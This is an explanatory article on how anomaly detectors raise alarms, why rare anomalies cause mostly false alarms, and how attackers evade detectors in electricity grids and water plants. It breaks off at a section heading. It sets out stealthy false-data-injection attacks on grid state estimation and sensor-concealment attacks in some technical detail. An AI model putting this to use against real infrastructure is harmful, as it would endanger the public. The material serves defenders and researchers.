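# Adversarial robustness and uncertainty estimates in deployed anomaly detectors

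## How an anomaly detector raises an alarm, and what robustness and uncertainty mean for it

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for observations that depart from what is normal. Banks run it on card payments, hospitals on heart rates, grid operators on meter readings and factories on photographs of their products. An anomaly detector is a program that gives each observation a score and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. It usually has to work without examples of what it is meant to catch. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that the few that do seldom cover everything that could go wrong. The usual approach is therefore to learn a model of normal data and treat departures from it as suspect.

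Adversarial robustness and uncertainty estimates both matter when deciding whether a detector is fit for use. Adversarial robustness is how well detection holds up against someone trying to defeat it. An uncertainty estimate is a testable statement of how far to trust an alarm rate or a single verdict. Whether it makes sense to demand both of any detector that guards something important depends a good deal on how detectors work.

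### From an observation to an alarm

Suppose an employee's account on an office network prints 400 pages and copies 3,000 files in one hour. The detector receives a short list of numbers describing that hour, called features: pages printed, files copied, time of day and failed logins. Somebody chose those features, and that choice limits what the detector can pick up. If nobody logged where the files went, for example, the model cannot recover that information.

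The detector compares those numbers with a model of normal data. Ruff and colleagues formally define normal behaviour as a probability distribution, and an anomaly as any observation where the probability density is below some small value. The distribution is known in only a few settings, such as those where a law of physics determines it, so engineers otherwise estimate it from past data. The estimate is complicated by context, because the same observation can be normal in one setting and anomalous in another. A freezing day is an anomaly in the Amazon but not in the Antarctic, and 400 printed pages may be normal at the end of a quarter.

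When engineers know the physics of a system, they can use a statistical residual test. A formula predicts what each sensor should read, and the residual is the difference between the prediction and the actual reading. The score is the sum of the squared residuals, each scaled by its sensor's noise. If the noise behaves as assumed, engineers can calculate in advance how often a healthy system's score will exceed any given value.

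Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no physical model. It finds the few directions along which normal data vary most and measures how far a new observation lies from the flat surface those directions span. In an office where printing and copying rise and fall together, an hour with a lot of both would lie close to the surface, while an hour of heavy copying and no printing would lie far from it.

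An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each observation through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal data well and unusual data badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. With only linear layers, it finds the same flat surface as PCA, while non-linear layers allow the surface to curve. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection*, find that PCA is weak on complex data because it assumes linear relationships, but is still attractive because it is simple and needs little computation.

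Distance and density methods directly compare an observation with past ones. Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis describe two common examples in *Quantifying the Confidence of Anomaly Detectors in Their Example-Wise Predictions*. A nearest-neighbour detector scores an observation by the distance to its k-th closest neighbour. An isolation forest scores it by how easily random cuts through the data separate it from the rest.

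Each of these methods gives an input an anomaly score, and a higher score means the input is less normal. The scores have no natural unit, so a nearest-neighbour score of 7 might be alarming in one dataset and routine in another, and it cannot be compared with an isolation forest's score. To get a yes or a no, someone has to pick a threshold. Perini and colleagues give the standard recipe, which is to guess the share of anomalies in the training data, say 1%, and set the threshold so that it cuts off the top 1% of training scores. If the training data are assumed to contain no anomalies, the threshold is the highest score among them. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) scores an input by counting the neurons of an existing network whose outputs leave their usual range, and its default threshold comes from the expected number of anomalies in the test data. These recipes are awkward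 to use because the operator needs a rough idea of how common anomalies are before having caught any.

Suppose the hour in question crosses the threshold. The detector raises an alarm, and a person has to decide what to do about it. The employee was preparing binders for a conference. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015) uses heavy copying and printing as an example of a statistical outlier with a harmless explanation. It also describes the opposite error, in which an analyst shown too much information may fail to recognise a real anomaly. The whole system therefore misses both the anomalies the detector doesn't flag and those the analyst doesn't recognise. If the detector catches 90% of real anomalies and the analyst recognises 80% of those, the system catches 72%.

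### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

When anomalies are rare, even a detector with high recall and a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Consider a network that produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are malicious. Its detector has a recall of 0.9 (it raises an alarm on 90% of real anomalies) and a false-alarm rate of 0.001 (it raises an alarm on one normal event in a thousand). Each day it catches 18 of the 20 malicious events and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real anomalies, is 18/1,018, or about 1.8%. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, one day's alarms take about 170 hours.

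Stefan Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published the following year, gives figures for a small site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day, and two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. Even if the detector flags all 20 malicious records, its false-alarm rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of its alarms are real. At that rate, a million records produce about 10 false alarms alongside the 20 real ones.

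| Recall | False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.001 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 0.00001 | 18 | 10 | 64% |

Doubling recall from 0.5 to 1.0 raises precision by only one percentage point, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of 100 raises it from under 2% to 64%.

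Axelsson thought that most operators would already have lost faith in a device when half its alarms were false, which is a precision of 50%. He based this on research on power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security, so the exact figure deserves little weight. It still seems safe to say that people respond less when more of the alarms are false, which means that an attacker can benefit from a noisy detector without tampering with it. Axelsson recalls old advice that the time to try a burglar alarm is during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

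The calculation counts events one by one, which slightly understates how useful the detector is. Axelsson's 20 malicious records belong to two intrusions, and an operator may need only one alarm from each. The operator could therefore raise the threshold, accept lower recall on single records and still notice most intrusions, unless the ten records of an intrusion all look equally normal, which a careful attacker will try to arrange.

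### What it means to withstand an attack

A claim that a detector is robust is incomplete without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of attacks and defences, defines robustness as the ability to keep outputs correct under malicious changes to the input, within a defined threat model.

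If the employee in the office account example were stealing the files, the goal would be to copy all 3,000 without raising an alarm. Attackers differ in how much they know about the detector. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters and can compute how each change to the input would affect the score. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe what happens, often with a limited number of tries. A real employee would probably fall between the two, knowing that the security team monitors file copying but not knowing the threshold.

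The employee can change the logged activity by spreading the copying over thirty hours at 100 files an hour, or by printing junk alongside it so that the two activities keep their usual proportion. Many experiments on images limit the size of the change so that the altered picture still looks the same to a person. Such a limit makes little sense for an account log, where the real constraint is that the employee must still get the files out.

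These tricks are called evasion. The attacker alters an input at the time of use so that a real anomaly scores as normal. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker manipulates the data the detector learns from. If the office retrains its detector every month, the employee can copy a few more files each week until the detector treats heavy copying as normal. In 2000, Axelsson listed this among the problems of anomaly detection.

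Robust accuracy, the share of verdicts that stay correct under attack, is a common measure in adversarial research, but it is close to useless for rare anomalies. If 20 events in a million are malicious, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.998% accurate, and no evasion can lower that figure. Recall alone is no better, because it ignores false alarms. Axelsson gives the example of identifying clowns by their red noses, which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. In the extreme case, a detector that flags everything has perfect recall against any attacker.

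Recall under attack should be compared at a fixed false-alarm rate, because lowering the alarm threshold can raise both. Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.001 and a recall of 0.9 on ordinary anomalies, but its recall drops to 0.3 against an attacker trying to evade it. Its maker lowers the threshold until recall under attack is back at 0.9, which raises the false-alarm rate to 0.02. The maker can now truthfully advertise 90% recall under attack, but the operator gets 20,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

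A milder version of this complaint applies to the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against false-alarm rate at every threshold. Hinkamp and colleagues report an average area of 0.79 for the weakest version of their detector on twelve tabular datasets, against 0.76 for the best competitor. That average gives full weight to false-alarm rates of 10% and 50%, but an operator with a million events a day can use only the far left of the curve, where false-alarm rates are lowest. They do compare false-alarm rates when choosing between designs, but an operator could not use the headline comparison to work out how many people to hire.

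Tekeste and colleagues also recommend testing with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, because some defences merely hide the signal that standard attack algorithms follow. They recommend reporting results with and without an attack together, under equal budgets, and disclosing how many tries the attacker had in a black-box test. A detector can pass all of these tests and still face attackers who behave quite differently from the one tested, so separate evidence is needed on what attackers do in practice.

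### Three things to be uncertain about

The example above assumed a false-alarm rate of 0.001, but in practice someone has to estimate the rate from a finite sample. If 10 of 10,000 normal events in a test raise alarms, the estimate is 0.001, but because ten is a small count, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. On a million events a day, that range means roughly 500 to 1,800 false alarms. Statisticians also use other tools to control the rate, such as conformal p-values, which turn the rank of a new score among held-out normal scores into a probability.

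Uncertainty about a single verdict is harder to define, because people mean different things by it. One meaning is the probability that this particular alarm is real. That probability should be calibrated, so that about 30% of the observations given a 30% chance of being an anomaly turn out to be anomalies. This is tractable when labels are available. *Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026) takes this approach to anomaly detection in computer logs. It uses a labelled dataset, treats a score between 0 and 1 as the stated confidence, and examines that confidence separately for correct and incorrect verdicts. But Perini and colleagues point out that calibration needs labels and that most anomaly detection has none.

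Without labels, it is easy to misinterpret an anomaly score. *Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2021) rightly notes that most anomaly scores leave the probability of an anomaly unclear. It proposes a detector whose scores for normal data should follow a standard bell curve, so that a score above 1.96 identifies an anomaly "with a 95% confidence level". The cut-off is wrong, since only 2.5% of that curve lies above 1.96, and the value that leaves 5% in the upper tail is about 1.64. The more serious problem is the base-rate fallacy again. A 5% chance that a normal observation scores this high is not a 5% chance that a high-scoring observation is normal. With 20 anomalies in a million events, a detector with perfect recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 50,000 false alarms and 20 real ones, so an alarm would have a 0.04% chance of being real.

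Perini and colleagues measure how likely the detector would be to reach the same verdict if it had been trained on a different sample of the same kind of data. Let n be the number of training observations, γ the expected share of anomalies among them, and t the number of training scores at or below the new observation's score. They first estimate p = (1 + t)/(2 + n), the probability that a randomly drawn score would be at or below the new one. The new observation raises an alarm if at least n(1 − γ) + 1 of n such draws are at or below its score, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that.

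With 1,000 training observations and γ = 1%, an observation that outscores 991 of them only just raises an alarm. The formula gives 0.46, so a different training sample would have reversed the verdict about half the time. An observation that outscores 995 of them gets 0.92. It is useful to know that a verdict is stable, but a stable verdict can still be wrong. Perini and colleagues call p an outlier probability, but it depends only on rank. An observation that outscores 99.5% of the training data gets a p of about 0.995 whether real anomalies are common or have never occurred.

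A detector can use such a measure for deferral, passing doubtful cases to a person. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (2023) uses the same idea of stability and has the detector withhold a verdict when its confidence falls below a second threshold. Setting this threshold too low lets too many errors through, and setting it too high withholds correct verdicts.

All of these calculations depend on the assumption that future normal data will resemble past normal data. The detector may no longer fit its data, and a larger sample from last month would not reduce that uncertainty. Normal data can change between the time someone builds a detector and the time someone uses it, which is called distribution shift. Ruff and colleagues mention changes in lighting and recording devices from a different manufacturer as ordinary causes. The training data may also have been wrong from the start,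 for instance if a machine was already wearing out unnoticed while engineers collected its "normal" readings.

Axelsson suspected a related weakness in tests that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency, on systems that search for the signatures of known attacks. Detection fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems, but false alarms did not rise to match. He guessed that the testers had varied the attacks but not the background traffic, so the tests included no new harmless activity that could trigger false alarms. He could not confirm this because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data. An operator can check whether the false-alarm rate has changed by periodically measuring it on recent events that people have investigated.

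### Why neither property implies the other

PCA shows that a detector can have trustworthy error rates but no resistance to attack. Its score is the distance from a flat surface that lies near the normal data. As Ruff and colleagues note, PCA perfectly reconstructs any point on that surface, however far the point is from the training data. The thief who prints junk in proportion to the stolen files moves along the surface, so the score stays near zero. The false-alarm rate is still what the operator measured, because it depends only on normal events and the thief has altered none of them. The stability measure would, if anything, make things worse, because it would assign a confidence close to 1 to the label "normal" for any score lower than most training scores.

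A detector can also be robust to adversarial changes and still raise many false alarms. Suppose a detector comes with a certificate, a proof that no change to an input smaller than a stated size can alter the verdict. Then the office installs new accounting software, and much of everyone's normal activity scores well above the alarm threshold. The certificate still holds, because no small change to those inputs would stop the false alarms. Tekeste and colleagues explicitly exclude natural distribution shift from their definition of adversarial robustness, so a detector can meet that definition even if its false-alarm rate triples.

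Robustness and uncertainty are still connected. Ruff and colleagues cite work in which methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs also made image classifiers harder to fool. Reporting recall under attack at a false-alarm rate of 0.001 also requires knowing that the actual rate is about 0.001. A robustness requirement therefore includes a small uncertainty requirement, but not vice versa.

Robustness should be a condition of deployment only where an attacker is plausible enough to include in the threat model, and one is much more plausible for an office network than for a camera over a conveyor belt. Uncertainty estimates should be required only if somebody would act on them. With 18 true alarms a day, the interval of 0.0005 to 0.0018 for the false-positive rate means that as many as one alarm in 28 or as few as one in a hundred could be real. It is not obvious that a security team facing 170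 hours of alarms a day would act differently in the two cases.

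## Electricity grids: a calibrated statistical test that chosen errors can pass

The control centre of an electricity grid runs a residual test on its meter readings, which works well for catching broken meters. But a few lines of algebra prove that an attacker who knows the network and controls the right meters can make false readings pass the test as often as genuine ones.

### How the test works

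Grid operators cannot measure everything they need to know, so they estimate some of it. Meters measure the power flowing along lines and entering at each bus, a junction where lines, generators and customers connect. A remote terminal unit at each substation sends the readings to the control centre, where software estimates the state of the network. The state consists of the voltage at every bus and its phase angle (how far the alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus). Operators use this estimate for contingency analysis, which checks what would happen if a line or generator failed.

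The power flowing between two buses depends mainly on the difference between their angles. When the differences are small, the relation is nearly linear, and engineers can write

z = Hx + e

where x lists the n unknown angles, z lists the m meter readings and e lists the meter errors. Engineers compute the matrix H from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. They call this the DC model, although the grid carries alternating current.

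The usual estimate is weighted least squares, x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz. This is the state whose predicted readings, Hx̂, are closest to the actual readings, z, when each meter is weighted by one over its error variance, so that precise meters count for more. These weights are in W. With more meters than unknowns, noisy readings almost never fit perfectly, and the difference that remains is the residual, r = z − Hx̂.

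The test compares the squared length of the residual with a threshold, τ². If the meter errors are independent and normal, and engineers scale each reading so that its error has variance 1, the squared length follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009, *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*). The operator picks a false-alarm rate α and sets τ² to the value that this distribution exceeds with probability α. Modern control centres still rely on weighted least squares and a chi-square test, according to *Cyber-Physical Risk Assessment for False Data Injection Attacks Considering Moving Target Defences* (2022).

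In a small example, three buses are connected in a triangle. One is the reference, so the unknowns are the angles at the other two. Each of the three lines has a meter with unit noise, and in suitable units H has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Apart from noise, the third reading should equal the first minus the second.

Suppose the readings are 10.3, 3.8 and 5.9. The first minus the second is 6.5, which is 0.6 more than the third, and least squares spreads this gap evenly over the three meters. The estimate is x̂ = (10.1, 4.0), the residual is (0.2, −0.2, −0.2) and its squared length is 0.12. With one degree of freedom and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 6.63, so there is no alarm. If the first meter broke and read 15.3, the squared length would rise to about 10.5 and trigger the alarm.

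The 1% false-alarm rate depends on the assumptions about noise. If the meters were twice as noisy as the engineers believed, it would be about 20%. Still, engineers can test a meter's noise, so this threshold has a firmer basis than one set by guessing the share of anomalies in the training data.

### Errors that leave the residual unchanged

Now suppose an attacker adds an error a to the readings, so that the control centre receives z + a. Liu and colleagues showed what happens if the attacker chooses a = Hc, where c is any list of n numbers that are not all zero. The new estimate is

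(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. The estimate is wrong by c, but the misfit is the same as before. Every entry of the residual is unchanged, so a test that looks for the largest single entry fails too.

In the triangle, c = (0.1, 0) gives a = (0.1, 0, 0.1). The readings become 10.4, 3.8 and 6.0, the estimate becomes (10.2, 4.0) and the squared residual is still 0.12. An error of 0.1 is a tenth of the meter noise, so it would hardly matter. But c = (100, 0) gives readings of 110.3, 3.8 and 105.9 with the same squared residual.

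Residual tests miss errors that make the readings match a different but physically possible state. Dán and Sandberg point out in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* that power engineers had long known this. Liu and colleagues added an attacker who produces such errors on purpose.

No threshold τ lets the test distinguish attacked readings from unattacked ones, because the derivation does not depend on τ. *Structural-constrained Methods for the Identification of Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) shows that the residual under attack depends only on the meter errors. The test therefore raises an alarm on attacked readings with probability α, the same as for unattacked ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its recall against this attack is 1%. If an operator lowered the threshold until half of all unattacked readings raised an alarm, the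 test would catch half the attacks, but only by chance. The false-alarm rate stays calibrated throughout because it describes random errors, not the errors an attacker chooses.

The threshold does matter against an attacker who controls too few meters to construct an exact Hc. In a longer version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) let the attacker use a = Hc + t, where t uses some of the slack the test leaves for noise. The limit on the error this attacker can cause is proportional to that slack. Lowering the threshold reduces the slack but causes more false alarms.

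### Which meters to protect

Suppose the operator secures the third meter in the triangle so that nobody can alter its reading. The third entry of a must then be zero, which rules out c = (0.1, 0). The attacker can switch to c = (0.1, 0.1), which gives a = (0.1, 0.1, 0). The third entry is zero because the third meter measures only the difference between the two angles, and both shift by the same amount.

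In general, an attack must leave every protected reading unchanged. If P is the set of protected meters and H_P contains their rows of H, the attacker needs a nonzero c with H_P c = 0. No such c exists if H_P has full column rank, meaning that the protected readings alone determine the whole state. If the rank is lower, such a c exists, and an attacker who controls all the other meters can use it. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* finds that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is both necessary and sufficient to detect such attacks. In the triangle, any two meters form such a set.

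This robustness requirement is unusually clear, since an engineer can check it by computing the rank of a matrix. It is also expensive to meet, because full column rank takes at least n protected meters, or about 300 of the 1,122 in a standard 300-bus test network. Dán and Sandberg reduced the number of sites by protecting whole substations, since one remote terminal unit carries all of a substation's readings. Every unprotected substation must then be next to a protected one, though this is not always enough. They thought that few meters could encrypt their readings, so they also worked out how to spend a budget too small for full protection.

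A bus with no generator and no customers must pass on as much power as it receives, so the estimator can treat this as a reading that nobody can falsify. *Leveraging Convex Relaxation to Identify the Feasibility of Conducting AC False Data* (2025) includes this among the conditions an attack must meet. The attacker must also leave the total power flowing between the attacked area and the rest of the grid unchanged.

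### How many meters and how much knowledge an attack takes

Liu and colleagues used the DC model to simulate their attacks on five standard test networks with 9 to 300 buses. Their results for the largest network, which has 1,122 meters, depend heavily on the attacker's goal.

| Attacker's aim and access | Meters needed |
|---|---|
| Any wrong estimate, choosing the best meters | 4 |
| Any wrong estimate, with meters picked at random | About 340 for a 60% chance of success |
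| A chosen error in one angle, leaving the others correct | About 10 for most angles, under 40 for all |
| Chosen errors in ten angles, leaving the others correct | 55 to 140 |

Four well-chosen meters were enough in all five networks, because most entries of H are zero. A bus at the end of a single line affects only four of the simulated readings: the power entering at that bus and at its neighbour, and the flow at each end of the line between them. Falsifying those four makes some demand appear to have moved to the neighbouring bus. The resulting error is probably not dangerous, so the figures for chosen errors are a better guide to the work a serious attack would take.

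In the 2009 simulations of chosen errors in several angles, the false values were 100 times the true estimates, which an operator would surely notice. The 2011 version used errors of twice the estimates and again needed 55 to 140 meters for ten angles. The number of meters depends on which entries of Hc are zero, and scaling c down leaves the same entries zero.

The attacker also needs to know H, which Liu and colleagues accept is a strong requirement. A grid's configuration changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre has the current version. For example, the third line in the triangle may have changed so that its row of H is now (1.2, −1.2), while the attacker still uses (1, −1). If c = (0.1, 0), the false readings disagree by only 0.02, far less than the noise, but if c = (100, 0), they disagree by 20, about ten standard deviations, and an alarm is practically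 certain. An outdated H therefore limits how large an attack can be without being detected. Moving target defence deliberately changes the grid's electrical properties so that the attacker's information goes out of date.

However, the attacker does not need an accurate model of the whole grid. In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) proved that, in the linear model, an attack still works after some lines change, as long as the attacker has not altered those lines' flow meters and the pattern of connections stays the same.

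An attacker may not need a model of the grid. Honest readings lie close to the surface formed by all possible values of Hx, so someone who records enough of them can estimate that surface with PCA, just as a detector would. Other methods, such as the one in *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021), extend these "blind" attacks to nonlinear estimators. But learning the surface does not give the attacker control of every meter. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) studies an attacker who has no model of the grid and can alter only some of the sensors. It argues that studies that ignore this limit can overstate an attack's reach, because the altered readings must still agree with the ones the attacker cannot change.

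Power flows in real grids are nonlinear. In the full AC model, z = h(x) + e, and the attack that exactly preserves the residual is a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂). The attacker therefore needs to know the current estimate x̂ as well as the network. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) considers this a real advantage for the operator, since an outsider would find it hard to obtain the same estimate.

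Teixeira and colleagues had already tested how much the advantage matters in practice. They used attacks designed for the linear DC model against control-centre software that had a nonlinear estimator and ran a network of 27 buses and 40 branches. Very large false values still passed undetected. The two findings are compatible because the test tolerates some misfit, so an attack can be inexact and still stay under the threshold. The experiment covered only one network, but its result makes it hard to dismiss the attack as a product of the DC model.

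### What a wrong estimate could do

A false estimate causes damage only if it leads to a bad decision. In *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (2015), Liang, Sankar and Kosut looked for attacks that would push as much power as possible through a chosen line after the operator adjusted the generators in response to the false data. In their simulations, moderate false shifts in demand could overload lines.

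A later study that Sankar and Kosut worked on, *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (Chu, Pinceti and colleagues, 2021), had a less alarming result. Its simulator also included contingency analysis and the software that adjusts generator output to respect the results of that analysis. Operators generally run a grid so that it can lose any one line or generator without overloading the rest, and this margin absorbed much of the attacks' effect. Attacks from the literature did not easily overload lines in normal operation. Even attacks designed around the whole system produced only overloads that would appear after some other component failed. The later study deserves more weight because it includes safety margins that real operators keep, but it leaves open the possibility that an attacker could cause an overload by falsifying readings and also disabling a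 line.

Chu and colleagues built a second detector that compares the estimate with trusted historical data, and it flagged the false state before the contingency analysis could use it. This works because a physically possible state can still be unlike anything the grid does at that time of day. *Machine Learning Methods for Attack Detection in the Smart Grid* (2015) found that learned detectors outperformed residual tests on these attacks, although an attacker can try to evade a learned detector too.

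More recent defences look for traces that attackers leave. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) concerns false data that neural networks generate without the noise of real meters. Checking for missing noise should help against an attacker who replaces readings with invented ones, but not against one who adds Hc to genuine readings, since those keep all their original noise.

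### Attacks on real grids

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an attacker using false data injection to corrupt a grid's state estimate. Such an attack could more easily go unnoticed than a cruder one, because a successful injection triggers no alarm. But an attack that caused a blackout would presumably lead to an investigation, and recent investigations describe other methods.

The best-documented recent case is the attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, covers attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that heats almost half a million homes and businesses. The attackers used wipers, programs that destroy data, and the report describes their objective as "purely destructive". In an August follow-up, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed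 that a second heat and power plant had been attacked in December.

The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026) reports that the security company Dragos found the attackers had broken into remote terminal units and communication equipment. They disabled some of this equipment beyond repair but did not cause a power cut. Dragos could not tell whether they had also tried to send operating commands. SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026) reports that the UK and the EU have since blamed Russia's Federal Security Service.

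There is less public evidence from elsewhere. A suspected Iranian attack took a small British generator offline for four days in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026), but nobody has published the method. In *Hacking the Grid*, Zonouz (2026) describes malware that sends normal-looking readings to a control room while it damages equipment. He and his colleagues demonstrated this in research, so it is not a field case.

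The attack in Poland does weaken the objection that outsiders cannot reach the meters. The attackers got into remote terminal units, which carry readings to the control centre, at many sites at once. To falsify readings consistently, they would still have needed access to a suitable set of them and enough knowledge of the network, whereas destroying the equipment required neither. The case also affects what "protected" should mean in the rank condition. Encrypting the link from a substation stops someone from altering readings in transit, but it does not stop a compromised terminal unit from encrypting and sending false ones.

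## Water plants: hiding an attack by falsifying sensor readings

Engineers can write equations for how the readings in a power grid should fit together. They can do the same for a single water tank, but modelling a whole network of tanks, pumps and valves takes far more work, so many researchers have trained detectors on recorded data instead. Attackers then have no equation from which to derive errors that are certain to leave the detector's score unchanged, but in experiments they have mostly evaded detection anyway.

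An attacker interferes with the plant's physical process, for example by running a pump that should be off, and falsifies sensor readings to keep the anomaly score low. Researchers call the falsification a concealment attack. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) gives the real example of Stuxnet, malware that slowed nuclear centrifuges and falsified the readings that would have revealed it.

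### A detector that learns how a plant behaves

In a typical plant, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) read the sensors and operate the pumps and valves. They also send the readings to a central supervisory system, which passes them to the detector. Many PLCs are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption, so someone with access to the network can change the readings before they reach the detector.

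Erba and colleagues attacked an autoencoder that earlier researchers had designed for water networks. It takes the readings from the last few time steps and reconstructs the latest ones. The anomaly score is the average squared error over all n sensors:

score = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is a reading and x̂ᵢ its reconstruction. The threshold is the value that 99.5% of the scores in the training data fall below. To reduce false alarms, the detector averages the score over a short window and raises an alarm only if that average is above the threshold.

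Because the score is an average of squared errors across sensors, a few sensors can determine whether the detector raises an alarm. Suppose a plant has 82 sensors and a threshold of 0.02. An attack on a pump causes a squared error of 0.5 at each of four sensors and 0.01 at each of the other 78. The score is 2.78/82, or about 0.034, which raises an alarm. If the attacker falsifies the four readings so that their errors are zero, and the other errors stay the same, the score drops to about 0.01, which is below the threshold.

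The researchers used two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated town water network with 43 sensors, read every 15 minutes, and includes a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. WADI comes from a real testbed in Singapore with reservoirs, consumer tanks, pumps and valves. The researchers used 82 of its sensors, read every second. The data covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks.

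When the attacker concealed nothing, the detector's recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI, and its false-alarm rate was about 0.01 on both. Both are measured per time step, so on WADI a false-alarm rate of 0.01 means about 14 minutes of false alarms in a normal day.

### Concealment with part of the sensors

Someone trying to hide an attack on a water network faces limits that rarely appear in experiments on images. Pumping stations and reservoirs can be kilometres apart, so the attacker may control only some of the sensors. The false readings have to agree with the genuine ones and with what the same sensors reported a moment earlier. The attacker also has to compute them before the next readings are due.

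The white-box attacker runs a copy of the detector. The attacker picks the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range and keeps the one that lowers the detector's score most. The attacker repeats this with other sensors until the score is below the threshold or the attempts run out.

The black-box attacker knows only that the detector works by reconstruction, and cannot practise on it because a failed attempt might raise the alarm. Instead, the attacker records normal traffic, trains another autoencoder on it, and passes the plant's anomalous readings through that network, which pulls them towards normal values. Both networks learn from the same plant, so if one reconstructs a reading accurately, the other tends to as well. Erba and colleagues compared both attacks with replay, a much simpler attack in which the attacker sends readings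 recorded at the same hour on an earlier day.

| Sensors under the attacker's control | Recall under replay | Recall under white-box attack | Recall under black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, those of one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, best 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI, those of one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

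The most striking result is the fall in recall from 0.68 to 0.12 when the attacker falsifies 4 of WADI's 82 sensors. However, this attack requires white-box knowledge and control of the four most useful sensors, which the researchers picked separately for each attack. An attacker who has broken into one PLC seems more realistic, although each of WADI's three PLCs handles a large share of the sensors. The one-PLC results in the table assume that the attacker can still read the whole network's traffic. When the black-box attacker could read and falsify only one PLC's sensors, recall was 0.45 on WADI and 0.39 on BATADAL. This attacker hides about a third of what the detector would otherwise have caught.

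Replaying recorded sensor readings hides an attack very well when the attacker controls every sensor, because the detector receives a genuine record of a normal day. Replaying only some of the sensors often makes the attack easier to detect, because yesterday's tank level does not match today's flow and the mismatch is an anomaly. Replaying 25 of the 43 BATADAL sensors raised the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.94.

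Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors, but their results for WADI don't fit that threshold. Replaying the best 4 sensors reduced recall to 0.44, and replaying 70 of the 82, or 85%, reduced it to 0.55. Replay raised recall only when it covered somewhere between 15 and 60 sensors. It is probably better to call partial replay unreliable than to treat 95% as a safe limit.

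If the operator of the BATADAL network secured 8 of its 43 sensors and an attacker replayed the other 35, the detector's recall would be 0.69, higher than if the attacker had concealed nothing. But a white-box attack on 35 sensors still brought recall down to 0.17. In a power grid, an engineer can check whether the protected meters are enough by computing the rank of a matrix. There is no equivalent check for a learned detector, so the operator can only test it by running attacks against it.

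The black-box attack did not depend much on the detector's details. Against two other kinds of neural network trained on BATADAL, an attacker controlling all 43 sensors reduced recall from 0.63 to 0.12 on one and from 0.67 to 0.18 on the other. The attacker also did not need to eavesdrop for long, because a quarter of the recordings of normal operation worked about as well as all of them.

These figures may make the detector look less useful than it is, since an operator doesn't need an alarm at every second of an attack, just one that somebody takes seriously. Because recall is calculated over time steps, a value of 0.12 could mean either that the detector missed nearly every attack completely or that it briefly raised an alarm during most of them.

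### A demonstration on the running testbed

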